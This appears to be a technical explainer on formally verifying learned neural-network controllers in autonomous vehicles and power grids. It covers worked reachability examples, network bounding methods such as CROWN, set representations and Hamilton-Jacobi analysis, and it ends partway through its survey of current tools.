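# Formal verification of learned controllers in power grids and autonomous vehicles

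## Grids and vehicles as differential equations, and what a safety proof states

A controller turns measurements into commands, such as how hard a car brakes or how much power a battery feeds into the grid. Engineers still design most controllers by hand. A learned controller is a function, usually a neural network, trained on examples or by trial and error. It tends to behave well in the cases it was trained on, but training doesn't guarantee that it will in others. Formal verification is an attempt to provide that guarantee by mathematical proof. This means writing equations for the physical system, combining them with the controller, and proving that under stated assumptions the combined system never enters a forbidden state.

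Autonomous vehicles and power grids can be studied together because differential equations describe both. In the University of Waterloo's *Who watches the AI watchman?*, the applied mathematician Jun Liu says that these equations can model anything that changes over time. A differential equation gives the rate at which a quantity changes, which can be used with a starting value to determine its later values. Control engineers call the physical system, as described by its equations, the plant. The plant and the controller act on each other, and together they form the closed loop.

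### One car following another

A small example comes from ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition in which research groups run their verification tools on shared problems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes an adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set speed unless the car ahead is too close. Here x is the controlled car's position, v is its speed, a is its acceleration and c is the acceleration the controller commands. A prime means "rate of change of".

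x′ = v
v′ = a
a′ = −2a + 2c − 0.0001v²

The first two equations define velocity and acceleration. In the third, the actual acceleration follows the commanded one with a lag of about half a second, and air drag reduces it slightly. The car in front obeys the same three equations with its own command, so six numbers describe the state of both cars at any moment.

The controller is a neural network with five layers of 20 neurons. Its inputs are the set speed (30), the desired time gap (1.4 s), the car's own speed, the distance to the car ahead and the difference between the two cars' speeds. Its output is the command c. The network computes a new command every 0.1 s, and the car holds it until the next one, which makes 50 commands in 5 s.

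At time zero the lead car brakes, with a command of −2. The specification requires the gap between the cars to stay at or above 10 m plus 1.4 times the follower's speed in m/s, for 5 s. The lead car starts between 90 and 110 m with a speed between 32 and 32.2 m/s, and the follower starts between 10 and 11 m with a speed between 30 and 30.2 m/s. The initial gap is therefore at least 90 − 11 = 79 m, and the required gap is at most 10 + 1.4 × 30.2 = 52.28 m, so the follower begins with at least 26.72 m to spare. A safety proof must show that the gap meets the requirement throughout the 5 s from every allowed start.

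A rough calculation shows that this is a fairly gentle test. If the follower simply held 30.2 m/s, the lead car would lose about 9 m/s in the 5 s and the gap would shrink from 79 m to about 67 m, still well above the required 52.28 m. If the follower slowed down, the gap would be larger and the required gap smaller. So any controller that never lets the car exceed 30.2 m/s passes, and the proof has to rule out a network that speeds up when it should not, somewhere in the range of starts. All four tools in the 2026 competition proved the property.

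### One generator, and then a whole grid

The grid's counterpart to the car equations is the swing equation. An alternating-current grid runs at one shared frequency, 50 or 60 Hz, and its large generators are heavy rotors that turn in step with it. Odunlami, Netto and Susuki (2025), in *Hybrid dynamical systems modeling of power systems*, write the motion of a single rotor as

δ′ = ω
Mω′ = Pm − Pe − Dω

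δ is the rotor's angle, measured against a reference that turns at the nominal frequency, and ω is how much faster than nominal the rotor turns. Pm is the mechanical power that the turbine puts in, and Pe is the electrical power that the grid takes out. M is the inertia and D is the damping. If customers switch on more load than the turbine supplies, the right-hand side becomes negative and the frequency falls, more slowly if M is large. A learned controller acts on the power terms, for instance by setting the output of the turbine or a battery.

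For a generator at the end of a single line, Pe equals b sin δ, where b is the strength of the connection. The sine produces behavior that the car equations lack. If the turbine supplies half of b, power balances at angles of 30 and 150 degrees. Near 30 degrees, a disturbed rotor swings back. Past 150 degrees, the line carries away less power than the turbine puts in, so the rotor speeds up and falls out of step with the grid.

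A real grid has many generators, and between them a network of lines that meet at nodes called buses. At every bus, the power flowing in has to equal the power flowing out at every instant. The bus voltages have to take whatever values make this true, and no equation gives their rate of change. The model therefore has two kinds of equation, and the pair is a differential-algebraic equation, or DAE:

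x′ = f(x, y, u, w)
0 = g(x, y, u, w)

The quantities with a rate of change are in x. *Dynamic Polytopic Template Approach to Robust Transient Stability Assessment* (2017) gives rotor angle and rotor frequency as the typical ones, and puts bus voltages and line currents in y. The commands are u, and outside influences such as load and uncontrolled generation are w. The split between x and y depends partly on speed. According to *Power System Differential-Algebraic Equations* (2015), time constants in a grid range from about a thousandth of a second, for switching in power electronics, to about 10 s, for the governors that regulate turbines. A study of slow rotor swings can therefore treat the network as balancing instantly. Even so, *A Frequency Domain Approach to Predict Power System Transients* (2021) estimates that a moderate grid of tens or hundreds of buses may need hundreds or thousands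 of equations.

If every load behaves like a fixed resistance (engineers say constant impedance), one can eliminate the second line by solving the network equations for the voltages and substituting the result into the first line, which leaves an ordinary differential equation. Many simulation tools assume constant impedance for this purpose, as *Solving Power System Differential Algebraic Equations Using Differential Transformation* (2019) notes. *An Open Source Power System Simulator in Python for Efficient Prototyping* (2021) eliminates the voltages this way for systems of up to 45 buses, with little loss of speed.

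Operators need to keep frequency within 0.5 Hz of nominal and every bus voltage within 5% of nominal; outside those bands, protective relays can start to disconnect equipment. Albustami, Taha and Johnson (2026) point out in *Power System CBFs* that the usual model reduction removes the variables that the voltage limit constrains, so a safety proof on the reduced model can cover frequency but omit voltage. One could recompute the voltages afterwards, but the results would depend on how the model treats loads. A load modeled as a fixed resistance draws only about 90% of its usual power at 95% of nominal voltage, so modeled demand falls when the grid is under stress. Much modern electronics instead holds its power constant, drawing more current as voltage drops.

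Simple models are still legitimate. *Reachability Analysis for Power Systems with Heterogeneous Resources via Jordan Transformation* (2026) develops its method on a model that replaces the detailed generator, including its voltage regulator and stabiliser, with the swing equation and a governor lag, and replaces the detailed lines with the DC approximation. This approximation treats all voltage magnitudes as nominal, which is acceptable for studying frequency but not voltage. The paper then checks the method against the detailed model, but by simulation rather than proof.

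Even with the full DAE, Albustami and colleagues assume that the algebraic equations determine the voltages uniquely near the operating point, and they consider the grid only between switching events. Grids switch often. Odunlami and colleagues give examples such as load shedding, transformer tap changes, capacitor banks, inverters that change mode, and microgrids that disconnect and reconnect. A model that combines smooth change with jumps is a hybrid system. The cruise control is a simple example because its command jumps every 0.1 s.

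### The claim itself

Nearly every safety result about such systems has the same form:

For every starting state in X0 and every disturbance that stays within W, the closed-loop state stays in the safe set S at all times from 0 to T.

Odunlami and colleagues instead ask whether any starting state leads to an unsafe state at some time. The system is safe if none does. The reachable set contains every state the closed loop can get into from X0, so safety means that no state reachable up to time T is unsafe.

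In the cruise control problem, X0 is the box of starting positions and speeds, with both accelerations at zero. W contains a single manoeuvre, braking with a command of −2. S is the set of states in which the gap is at least 10 plus 1.4 times the follower's speed, and T is 5 s.

If X0 allowed the follower to start as far forward as 40 m, the smallest initial gap would be 50 m, less than the 52.28 m required at a speed of 30.2. The claim would then be false at time zero, regardless of the network's output.

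If the lead car brakes harder, at a command of −8, a follower that held its speed would drop below the required gap after a little more than 3 s, so the network now has to brake. The original W is also narrow. A proof for a command of −2 does not cover a command of −1, which is physically milder but would give the network different inputs, and nobody has shown how it responds to them.

The horizon T matters just as much, because a guarantee for 5 s doesn't cover what happens afterward. The follower that holds 30.2 m/s passes the 5 s test, but between 6 and 7 s its distance to the lead car falls below the required gap, and shortly after 10 s it hits the lead car.

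Sasaki and colleagues introduce the problem as a check for collisions, but their formal requirement for S is much stricter. A requirement of only a positive gap between cars would be easier to prove but less useful, because a car 1 m behind another at motorway speed would count as safe.

The claim also includes the description of the closed loop, even details that look harmless. In another problem from the same competition, a network steers a pendulum every 0.05 s. From any start in a small box, the pendulum's angle must stay between 0 and 1 radian from 0.5 s to 1 s. Three tools proved that it does. The fourth, immrax, models the network as acting continuously instead of in steps, and a run of that model from the upper corner of the starting box violates this requirement. The results don't contradict each other because they concern two different closed loops, and only the one with stepwise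 control satisfies the requirement.

### Safety, stability and getting somewhere

Safety is one of several properties one might want to prove, and people easily confuse them. Another is stability, which means that the system settles. Liu compares a stable system to a ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl and stays there. The usual tool for proving stability is a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that keeps falling as the system moves.

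Stability does not imply that the frequency stays within its limits, nor the reverse. A generator whose frequency drops 0.8 Hz after a disturbance and then returns to nominal is stable, but it has broken the 0.5 Hz limit, and relays may have disconnected equipment before it recovered. If the damping D in the swing equation is zero, a rotor given a slight push swings around its balance point forever, yet the frequency never leaves the band if the push was small enough. Stability proofs for learned grid controllers usually start from the swing equation, and they need an additional argument to show that the frequency stays within its limits along the way.

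A third kind of requirement is that the system reaches a target. The ARCH-COMP problems include a cart on a spring that carries a rotating weight. One of its controllers has to keep the system within a box for 20 s, while two others have to bring the cart into a target region within 5 s. Computer scientists call a requirement that something good eventually happens a liveness requirement. A safety proof would not rule out a useless cruise controller that brakes to a standstill and stays there, because such a controller still keeps its distance from the car ahead.

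### Why simulation does not settle the matter

Power engineers today mostly check safety by simulation. Albustami and colleagues describe how engineers pick a handful of contingencies, simulate the response, and check whether frequency and voltage stay within bounds. This takes little compute and finds many faults, but a safety claim covers every case in a continuum, and a finite number of simulations cannot establish that.

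In the cruise control problem, four of the six starting numbers vary. Trying ten values of each would take 10,000 runs, and none of them would prove anything about the starts in between. If the disturbance can also vary over time, as load on a grid does, no sampling plan can come close to covering the possibilities. Even a single run is an approximation, because a simulator advances in small steps and rounds its numbers. For this reason, when CORA, one of the ARCH-COMP tools, finds a violation in its initial random simulations, it recomputes that run with guaranteed error bounds before reporting anything.

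A verification method is sound if it never declares an unsafe model safe, and complete if it also proves every true claim. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "don't know" is sound. It is harder to build a sound method that often gives a definite answer.

Most verification tools compute an over-approximation, a larger set that is certain to contain the exact reachable set. If the larger set contains no unsafe states, the real system cannot reach one, and the tool reports *verified*. If it does contain an unsafe state, the real system may or may not be able to reach that state. *Sampling-Based Resolution-Complete Algorithms for Safety Falsification of Linear Systems* (2008) concludes that over-approximation can prove safety but cannot disprove it. Disproving safety requires the exact reachable set or a counterexample, which is a specific initial state and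 disturbance that lead to a violation. The tool reports *falsified* if it finds a counterexample, and *unknown* if it finds neither a proof nor a counterexample.

An "unknown" result reflects the tool more than the system. In one ARCH-COMP problem, a small drone has to reach a certain height and hold it. JuliaReach returned "unknown" because the reachable sets it computed were too coarse, although its simulations looked fine. Two other tools, CORA and CROWN-Reach, verified the same drone.

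### How hard the question is in general

No algorithm can correctly decide reachability for every hybrid system, so even a better program would sometimes have to return "unknown". Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998) proved in *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* that reachability is undecidable in this sense even for systems with only a finite set of modes, some clocks and a single stopwatch that can pause. Such a system can imitate a simple computer, and no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary computer program ever halts.

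*On Reachability for Hybrid Automata over Bounded Time* (2011) considers systems whose quantities change at rates within fixed intervals. A time limit makes it decidable whether such a system can reach a given state if no rate is negative, but the question stays undecidable if rates of both signs can occur. Grid frequency both rises and falls, so a model of it needs rates of both signs.

Many learned controllers are ReLU networks, which are themselves hard to verify. In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) defines them as networks in which each layer forms weighted sums of its inputs, adds constants, and then either passes the results on or applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each ReLU neuron is therefore either on or off. For any fixed on/off pattern, the network is a linear function that a computer can check quickly, but a network the size of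 the cruise controller, with 100 ReLU neurons, has up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10³⁰.

*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) repairs a 2017 proof that reachability for ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. It shows that the difficulty comes from the number of neurons that can each be on or off. The problem is solvable in polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons is bounded, but without that bound it is NP-complete even for a single layer. In practice, restricting the inputs to a small box rules out most on/off patterns, and verification tools rely on this.

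A closed loop applies the network repeatedly. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) studied ReLU networks only four neurons wide that receive their own output as their next input. If the limit on the number of steps is written in unary, as a row of tally marks, deciding whether the network can reach a given region is NP-complete. If the limit is written in ordinary digits, it can be exponentially larger than its written length, and the problem becomes NEXP-complete, which provably rules out a polynomial-time algorithm. With no limit, the problem is undecidable. Keeping the network narrow therefore doesn't avoid the difficulty, which comes from the number of steps. These are worst-case results, though. The networks in the proof simulate computers, and a trained cruise controller has no particular reason to resemble one.

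Some of the hardness also comes from requiring an unrealistically precise verdict on systems that miss the unsafe region by an infinitely thin margin. Gao, Kong and colleagues (2014), in *Delta-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems*, relaxed that requirement. Their method returns either "safe", which is exact, or "δ-unsafe", meaning that some numerical change of size at most δ would make the system violate its requirement. When time and the number of jumps are bounded, this question is decidable for a wide class of nonlinear systems. The loss of precision seems acceptable, since few engineers would want to certify a grid that a tiny perturbation could push past its limits.

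Abou El Wafa and Platzer (2026), in *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability*, need no δ and no time limit. They restrict the language of claims, roughly by requiring "greater than" in place of "at least", and show that a computer can find a proof of every true reachability claim in the restricted language. Because these are claims that a system *can* reach some state, they are better suited to finding violations, or proving that a goal is within reach, than to proving that a car or a grid never leaves its safe set.

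## Reachability analysis of a system with a neural network in the loop

Engineers had tools to over-approximate the reachable set of a system with an ordinary controller well before anyone put a neural network in the loop. A network adds the step of bounding its output, and most of the difficulty lies in connecting that step to the rest of the calculation.

### One control period

The plant runs continuously but the controller acts at fixed times, so the calculation goes one control period at a time. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *POLAR-Express*, describe the procedure that most tools share:

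1. Take a set that contains every possible current state.
2. Bound the network's output over that set, which gives a range of possible commands.
3. Carry the set through the differential equation for one period, holding the command constant at an unknown value in the range. This produces a chain of sets called flowpipes, each containing all trajectories during a short stretch of time.
4. Compare every flowpipe with the unsafe set.
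5. Enclose the states at the end of the period in a new set, and repeat.

We can work the first period of the cruise control problem by hand. The follower starts between 10 and 11 m, at 30 to 30.2 m/s, with zero acceleration. Suppose step 2 shows that the command c lies between −1 and 0.5. The acceleration obeys a′ = −2a + 2c − 0.0001v², and we can guess a box and then check it instead of solving this equation.

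We guess that for the next 0.1 s the acceleration stays between −0.25 and 0.15 and the speed between 29.9 and 30.3. Everywhere in that box, a′ is between −2.40 and 1.42, so in 0.1 s the acceleration can't fall below −0.24 or rise above 0.15. The speed can't leave the range from 29.97 to 30.22. Both ranges fit inside the guess, which proves that no trajectory leaves the box during the period. If one did, it would be inside the box until it first crossed the edge, but the rates there are too small for it to have reached the edge in that time.

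The follower therefore gets no further than about 14 m. The lead car starts at 90 m or more and moves forward, so the gap is at least 75 m throughout the period. The required gap is at most 52.4 m, so the requirement is met in the first of the 50 periods. Software does the same calculation with finer pieces, and it rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up so that rounding errors can't invalidate the proof.

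The same method can handle bounded sensor noise, which only widens the set of inputs in step 2, but not camera images, because nobody has a usable equation for computing the pixels from the state of the world.

### Bounding the network

A ReLU network alternates weighted sums, which are easy to bound, with ReLU functions, which are not. CROWN, a widely used bounding method, encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. Let z be the input of one neuron and suppose z lies between l and u. If u is at most 0, the output is exactly 0, and if l is at least 0, the output is exactly z. If l is negative and u positive, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, give the bounds as

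αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope α between 0 and 1. With l = −1 and u = 3, the upper line is 0.75z + 0.75. It touches the ReLU at both ends of the range and is furthest off at z = 0, where it gives 0.75 instead of 0.

Lines have an advantage over plain ranges when neurons are combined. For example, the small network N(x) = ReLU(x + 2) − ReLU(x) has a true output between 1 and 2 when x is between −1 and 3. Plain interval arithmetic puts the first neuron between 1 and 5 and the second between 0 and 3, then subtracts to get a range from −2 to 5. That range allows for the first neuron being at its smallest while the second is at its largest, which can't happen because both have the same input.

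When lines bound the neurons, the first neuron is exactly x + 2, since its input is never negative. Subtracting the second neuron's upper line gives the lower bound on N, x + 2 − (0.75x + 0.75) = 0.25x + 1.25, which is at least 1. Subtracting its lower line with α = 1 gives the upper bound, x + 2 − x = 2. These bounds match the true range, from 1 to 2. With α = 0 the upper bound would have been 5, so the choice of slope matters, and a variant called α-CROWN searches for good slopes automatically.

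In a deep network, the tool works backward from the output to the input, one layer at a time. For a lower bound, it replaces each ReLU with its lower line where the coefficient is positive and its upper line where the coefficient is negative. Li and colleagues compare the amount of computation to that of computing a gradient, the basic operation of training.

When the bounds are too loose to prove the property, the tool can use branch-and-bound, which splits the input box and bounds each part separately. In the example, cutting at x = 0 leaves the second neuron always off in one half and always on in the other, so the bounds become exact with any slope. In a large network, a cut fixes only some of the neurons as always on or always off, and the tool keeps cutting the parts that remain unproved. It can cut the longest side of a box, but it is usually better to cut the side with the largest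 product of width and slope of the current linear bound. It can also split on a neuron instead of an input, treating "on" and "off" as separate cases. A graphics processor can process tens of thousands of parts at once.

### Keeping the state and the command together

Good bounds on the network don't guarantee good bounds on the closed loop. Suppose the state changes over one control period according to x_next = x + 0.5u, and the controller computes u = −x. Then x_next = 0.5x, so the state halves at every step. Let x start between 1 and 2.

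A tool that follows the five steps with plain ranges first finds that u lies between −2 and −1, which is exact. It then adds half of this range to the range of x, as if any x could occur with any u. The smallest sum is 1 − 1 = 0 and the largest is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5.

| Step | True set | x and u treated as independent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | [1, 2] | [1, 2] |
| 1 | [0.5, 1] | [0, 1.5] |
| 2 | [0.25, 0.5] | [−0.75, 1.5] |
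| 10 | [0.001, 0.002] | [−28.8, 28.8] |

The computed width grows by 50% at each step, while the true width halves. The computed set is still sound because it always contains the true one, but it is useless. If the specification requires x to stay positive, the proof fails at the first step, even though the controller doesn't come close to violating that requirement in the first few steps.

The mistake is to combine x = 1 with u = −2, a command that the controller gives only at x = 2. Substituting u = −x before taking any ranges avoids this by keeping u as a function of x. The update becomes x_next = 0.5x, which gives the exact reachable sets.

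For a real network, CROWN supplies a linear function and a bound on its error. If u is within 0.1 of −x, then x_next is within 0.05 of 0.5x. The first set becomes [0.45, 1.05] and the second [0.175, 0.575]. Each step adds new error but halves the error carried over from earlier steps, so the width of the set approaches 0.2 instead of growing without limit.

Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021) apply this idea to linear plants in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*. They note that earlier methods applied both extreme commands at every state, which a real controller would almost never do. Their method substitutes CROWN's linear bounds into the plant equation, then finds the largest and smallest next state by linear programming, or by a formula if the current set is a box. The difference can decide whether a proof succeeds. When Wang and colleagues fed only CROWN's output ranges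 into a flowpipe tool, the result was inconclusive on a cruise control benchmark that their own tool verified in seconds.

The same loss can happen between one period and the next. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) distinguishes concrete analysis, which encloses the result of each step in a box and starts the next step from that box, from symbolic analysis, which treats several steps as one function. Concrete analysis takes less computation, but each new box discards any relation between the state variables, such as a higher speed going with a shorter gap.

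### Boxes, zonotopes and Taylor models

The shape of the sets determines which relations between variables a tool can preserve. The simplest shape is a box, which gives each variable its own interval. A box in n dimensions needs only 2n numbers and is trivial to check against a limit, but its sides are always parallel to the axes, so it can't represent relations between variables.

Repeatedly enclosing the set of possible states in an upright box can greatly overestimate its size, which engineers call the wrapping effect. For example, near the balance point of a lightly damped rotor, and with suitable units, the angle and speed trace circles, so a square of possible states rotates. When the square has turned by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it is 1.41 times as wide. Drawing a new box every 45 degrees makes the computed set 16 times as wide after one full swing, although the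 true set is back where it started.

A zonotope is a center plus a sum of fixed directions, each multiplied by its own number between −1 and 1. Its sides need not be parallel to the axes, so it can represent the relation between x and u from the earlier example. If x = 1.5 + 0.5s and u = −1.5 − 0.5s, with the same s in both, then x + 0.5u = 0.75 + 0.25s, which runs from 0.5 to 1. Zonotopes can be rotated, stretched and added exactly, so they suit linear plants well. But nonlinear steps and new disturbances add directions, and the tool occasionally has to merge some of them, which enlarges the set. Zonotopes are also convex and have flat sides, so they fit curved sets badly.

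Polynomial zonotopes allow powers and products of the numbers s, which helps with terms such as the v² in the cruise control's air drag. If x = 1.5 + 0.5s, then x² = 2.25 + 1.5s + 0.25s², which a polynomial zonotope stores exactly, with a range of 1 to 4. An ordinary zonotope has to replace s² with a new independent number between 0 and 1, which widens the range to between 0.75 and 4. However, the exact range of a polynomial in many variables is hard to compute, so even comparing a polynomial zonotope with the unsafe set requires further approximation.

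A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval, called the remainder, that bounds the polynomial's error. *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (Le, McCandless and colleagues, 2026) gives the rules for calculating with Taylor models. The sum of two Taylor models is the sum of their polynomials plus the sum of their remainders. Their product has the product of the polynomials as its polynomial, and its remainder combines each old remainder with the range of the other polynomial. For example, if s lies between −1 and 1 and a quantity equals s to within 0.1, its square equals s² to within 0.21.

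In reachability analysis, the polynomial's variables are usually the starting states, so the tool has an approximate formula for the current state in terms of the starting state. It can use this formula to trace a possible violation back to the starting states that might cause it. Wang and colleagues point out that polynomial zonotopes have a similar form but use different variables, so they don't provide this link to the starting states.

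The number of terms is the main computational burden. A polynomial of degree 4 can have 210 terms with 6 variables and 1,820 with 12. With 100 variables, a modest number for a grid, it can have about 4.6 million, and the tool needs such a polynomial for every state variable.

Remainders are also ordinary boxes, so they suffer from the wrapping effect. POLAR-Express reduces this effect by storing each remainder with the linear maps applied to it and computing the resulting range only at the end. The running time then grows quadratically with the number of layers rather than linearly. Le and colleagues instead use shrink wrapping, which absorbs a remainder that gets too large into the polynomial.

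A polynomial that approximates the activation function more closely can still produce a larger final error. Wang and colleagues compare two approximations of the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function that some networks use in place of ReLU. The first has the smaller error on its own, at most 0.0002. But when the input is itself a Taylor model with some error, the first approximation gives a final remainder of about ±0.047 and the second about ±0.025. Their tool therefore tries both kinds and keeps whichever gives the smaller remainder after being combined with the input's Taylor model.

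### Splitting the start, and the cost of time

Splitting the starting set improves any of these methods. In the halving example, the method that treats x and u as independent gives [0, 1.5] after one step. If it handles [1, 1.5] and [1.5, 2] separately, it gives [0.25, 1] and [0.5, 1.25]. Together these cover [0.25, 1.25], which halves the excess over the true set.

Splitting the starting set only delays the problem, because each piece still grows by half at every step. With ten pieces, each starts 0.1 wide and after six steps is wider than the whole starting set was. Ten times the work therefore delays the problem by about six steps.

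The number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of variables. Four starting values vary in the cruise control, so cutting each range into ten makes 10,000 pieces. For a grid model with 100 uncertain starting values, cutting each range in half would make 2¹⁰⁰ pieces. Everett and colleagues use fewer pieces by simulating some trajectories first and cutting only those pieces whose computed sets extend beyond the simulated trajectories. This helps when a few directions cause most of the error, but the growth is still exponential when many do.

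More frequent control steps can widen the computed set further. The update x_next = x + 0.5u describes a plant with x′ = u whose controller acts every 0.5 s. Over 5 s, treating x and u as independent widens the set 58-fold. If the controller acts every 0.1 s, the set widens 117-fold over 50 smaller updates. Wrapping is even more sensitive to the number of steps. The rotor's box grows 16-fold per swing with 8 enclosures but about 335-fold with 80. A faster controller may well work better for the car or the generator, but the analysis can lose information at more steps.

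The horizon has a stronger effect because the errors multiply. Doubling it from 5 s to 10 s squares the factor of 58, to more than 3,000. The network also adds feedback. Everett (2021) explains in *Neural Network Verification in Control* that the network's output affects its next input, so a loose bound in one period enlarges the input set in the next. With a larger input set, more neurons could be either on or off, which loosens the next bound.

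Exact sets avoid this but become too complex. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) represents the reachable sets of a closed loop with a ReLU network exactly and finds that their complexity grows with the number of undecided neurons. That number depends on the size of the starting set, the size of the network and the number of steps. The paper then caps the complexity, which makes the sets over-approximations.

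A method that keeps the dependence can still follow a loop over a long horizon if the loop contracts strongly. In the example with an error of 0.1, the width settled at 0.2 because the controller kept pulling the states together. A lightly damped grid contracts slowly, so errors build up for longer.

### Working backward from a collision

Reachability analysis can also work backward from the unsafe set to find the states that lead into it. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability does this for the best possible controller facing the worst possible disturbance, and *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a game between the two. Let g(x) be a function, such as the distance to an obstacle, that is positive in safe states and zero or negative in unsafe ones. The value function V(τ, x) is the smallest value g takes in the τ seconds after the system starts from state x, when the controller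 acts to maximize that value and the disturbance acts to minimize it.

If V is zero or negative, the disturbance can force a failure within τ seconds whatever the controller does. These states form the backward reachable tube. The value function satisfies

max{ ∂V/∂τ − H(x, ∇V), V − g(x) } = 0, with V(0, x) = g(x)

where H(x, p) is the largest value of p · f(x, u, d) that the controller can secure by its choice of u when the disturbance d responds as badly as possible. Here f gives the rates of change of the state, and ∇V is the list of slopes of V in each state variable. So H is the rate at which V changes along the trajectory when both sides play their best. The second entry, V − g, ensures that V is never above g, since the smallest future distance can't be larger than the present one.

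A car heading for a stationary obstacle gives a solution that one can check by hand. Let r be the distance, v the speed and b the strongest braking, so r′ = −v and v′ = −u, with u between 0 and b. Given enough time to stop, the smallest distance under full braking is

V = r − v²/(2b)

V has slope 1 in r and −v/b in v, so H is the maximum of −v + uv/b over u, which is zero at u = b. V doesn't depend on τ once the car has had time to stop, so the first entry is zero, as the equation requires. At 20 m/s with braking of 8 m/s², v²/(2b) is 25 m. A car 24 m away at that speed hasn't hit anything, but it is already in the backward tube, so no controller can prevent the collision.

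Unlike the forward method, this does not test a particular network. A state outside the tube is safe only if the controller responds well, and a trained network might not. To study a particular network, one can replace u with the network's command, leaving the disturbance as the only free input. The usual version is still useful for learned controllers because it shows which states any controller must avoid and provides a safe fallback command while the car is driving.

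The equation is hard to solve because classical solvers store V at every point of a grid covering the state space. For a collision problem with two aircraft and three state variables, Givens and colleagues use 81 points per variable, or 531,441 in total. At the same resolution, the six variables of the cruise control would need about 280 billion points. One generator is easy because it has only two variables, an angle and a speed, but ten generators have 20 variables and would need more than 10³⁸ points. Exact solutions in higher dimensions are possible when the system separates into self-contained subsystems, but generators on a shared power grid usually can't be separated this way.

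DeepReach avoids the grid by training a neural network to satisfy the equation at sampled points. This extends the method to more dimensions, but the result is no longer sound, because the trained network never satisfies the equation exactly and the training penalizes errors in both directions equally. Where the first entry is positive, it pushes the learned V above the true V, and the network can then label an unsafe state safe.

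ConDR changes the training so that errors tend to be cautious. It computes V as g minus a term that can't be negative, which guarantees V ≤ g whatever the network's weights. It also trains the first entry toward −ε instead of zero to leave a margin for error. Givens and colleagues prove that the exact solution of this shifted equation lies below the true V by at most ετ, so its unsafe set contains the true one without being much larger. In tests on four systems with up to 13 state variables, ConDR had the lowest rate of unsafe states labeled safe and the lowest collision rate.

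That theorem applies to the exact solution, which the trained network only approximates. For the network itself, they prove that if V ≤ g and the first entry is at most δ everywhere, then every state that is truly unsafe over the horizon T has a learned value of at most δT. Treating all states with V up to δT as unsafe therefore restores the guarantee. However, a finite number of samples can show only that the bound on the first entry probably holds everywhere.

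*Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) obtains formal error bounds on the learned value function and uses them to derive two sets, one guaranteed to contain the true reachable set and one guaranteed to lie inside it. Gim, Yang and Kim (2026), in *Certified Approximation of Probabilistic Reachable Sets via Parabolic Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs Equations*, treat systems with random noise and keep certification separate from the training loss. They carry out a complete certification for a game with one state variable. In ten dimensions, they only compare neural candidates with a reference solution, finding about one percent error on the slices tested. Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, search for states that the network misclassifies and retrain on them, which enlarged the certified regions and shortened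 certification on every benchmark they tried. Value functions can now be learned for systems with well more dimensions than grid-based solvers can handle, but certification hasn't kept up.

### How the closed-loop verifiers developed

The forward tools grew out of research on hybrid systems. By the mid-2010s SpaceEx could compute flowpipes for linear plants, and Flow* and CORA for nonlinear ones. Separately, researchers had begun to bound the outputs of neural networks, largely because tiny changes to an image could fool a classifier. Researchers then combined the two approaches, but according to *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), the early combinations often had large over-approximation errors, mostly for the reason the halving example shows.

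The first dedicated tools each preserved the relation between state and command. *ReachNN* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2019) compares its method with two earlier tools, Sherlock and Verisig. Sherlock replaced the network with a piecewise polynomial and an error bound, but worked only for ReLU networks. Verisig converted the network into a hybrid system, and worked only for networks with smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid.

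Verisig represents a sigmoid neuron as a differential equation. If a quantity s starts at 0.5 and obeys s′ = z·s(1 − s), then after one unit of time it equals the sigmoid of z. A tool that can handle differential equations can therefore treat the neuron as a small extra plant. The translation is exact, but a large network produces a prohibitively large hybrid system.

ReachNN approximates the whole network by a Bernstein polynomial, which needs only the network's outputs at points on a grid. This works for ReLU, sigmoid or mixed activations because it requires only a limit on how fast the network's output can change with its input. ReachNN estimates that limit by analyzing the network, and uses it to bound the polynomial's error. However, the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A polynomial of degree 3 in each variable needs 16 points for two inputs and almost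 17 million for twelve. NNV, published in 2020, instead goes through the network layer by layer using star sets, which are linear images of regions defined by linear inequalities.

Verisig 2.0 and POLAR-Express later combined the two ideas by carrying Taylor models through the network one layer at a time. The polynomial is still a function of the initial states, but each approximation covers only one neuron. For a ReLU whose input lies between −1 and 3, the linear Bernstein approximation is the same as CROWN's upper line and has a maximum error of 0.75. A quadratic Bernstein approximation reduces the maximum error to 0.56.

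### Current methods

The α,β-CROWN verifier that Li and colleagues describe in their 2026 tutorial accepts any function made of supported operations, including sums, products, divisions, sines and ReLUs, and has linear bounds for each operation. For example, the sine in the swing equation lies above its chord and below its tangents for angles between 0 and 180 degrees. A user can therefore enter the plant's update and the controller as one function, x_next = f(x, π(x)), where π is the network. The verifier then propagates linear bounds through both, which preserves the relation between x and u = π(x) within the step.

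To verify a property, the tool first looks for a counterexample by starting from many points and following the gradient toward a violation. If it finds none, it computes the bounds once over the whole box, which is sometimes enough for a proof. Otherwise it begins branch-and-bound and continues until it has proved every part, found a violation or run out of time. For reachability, the tool bounds one step, uses the resulting box as the next input and repeats. This is simple and fast, but it is concrete analysis in FABRIC's sense, so it loses the relations between the state variables at the end of each step.

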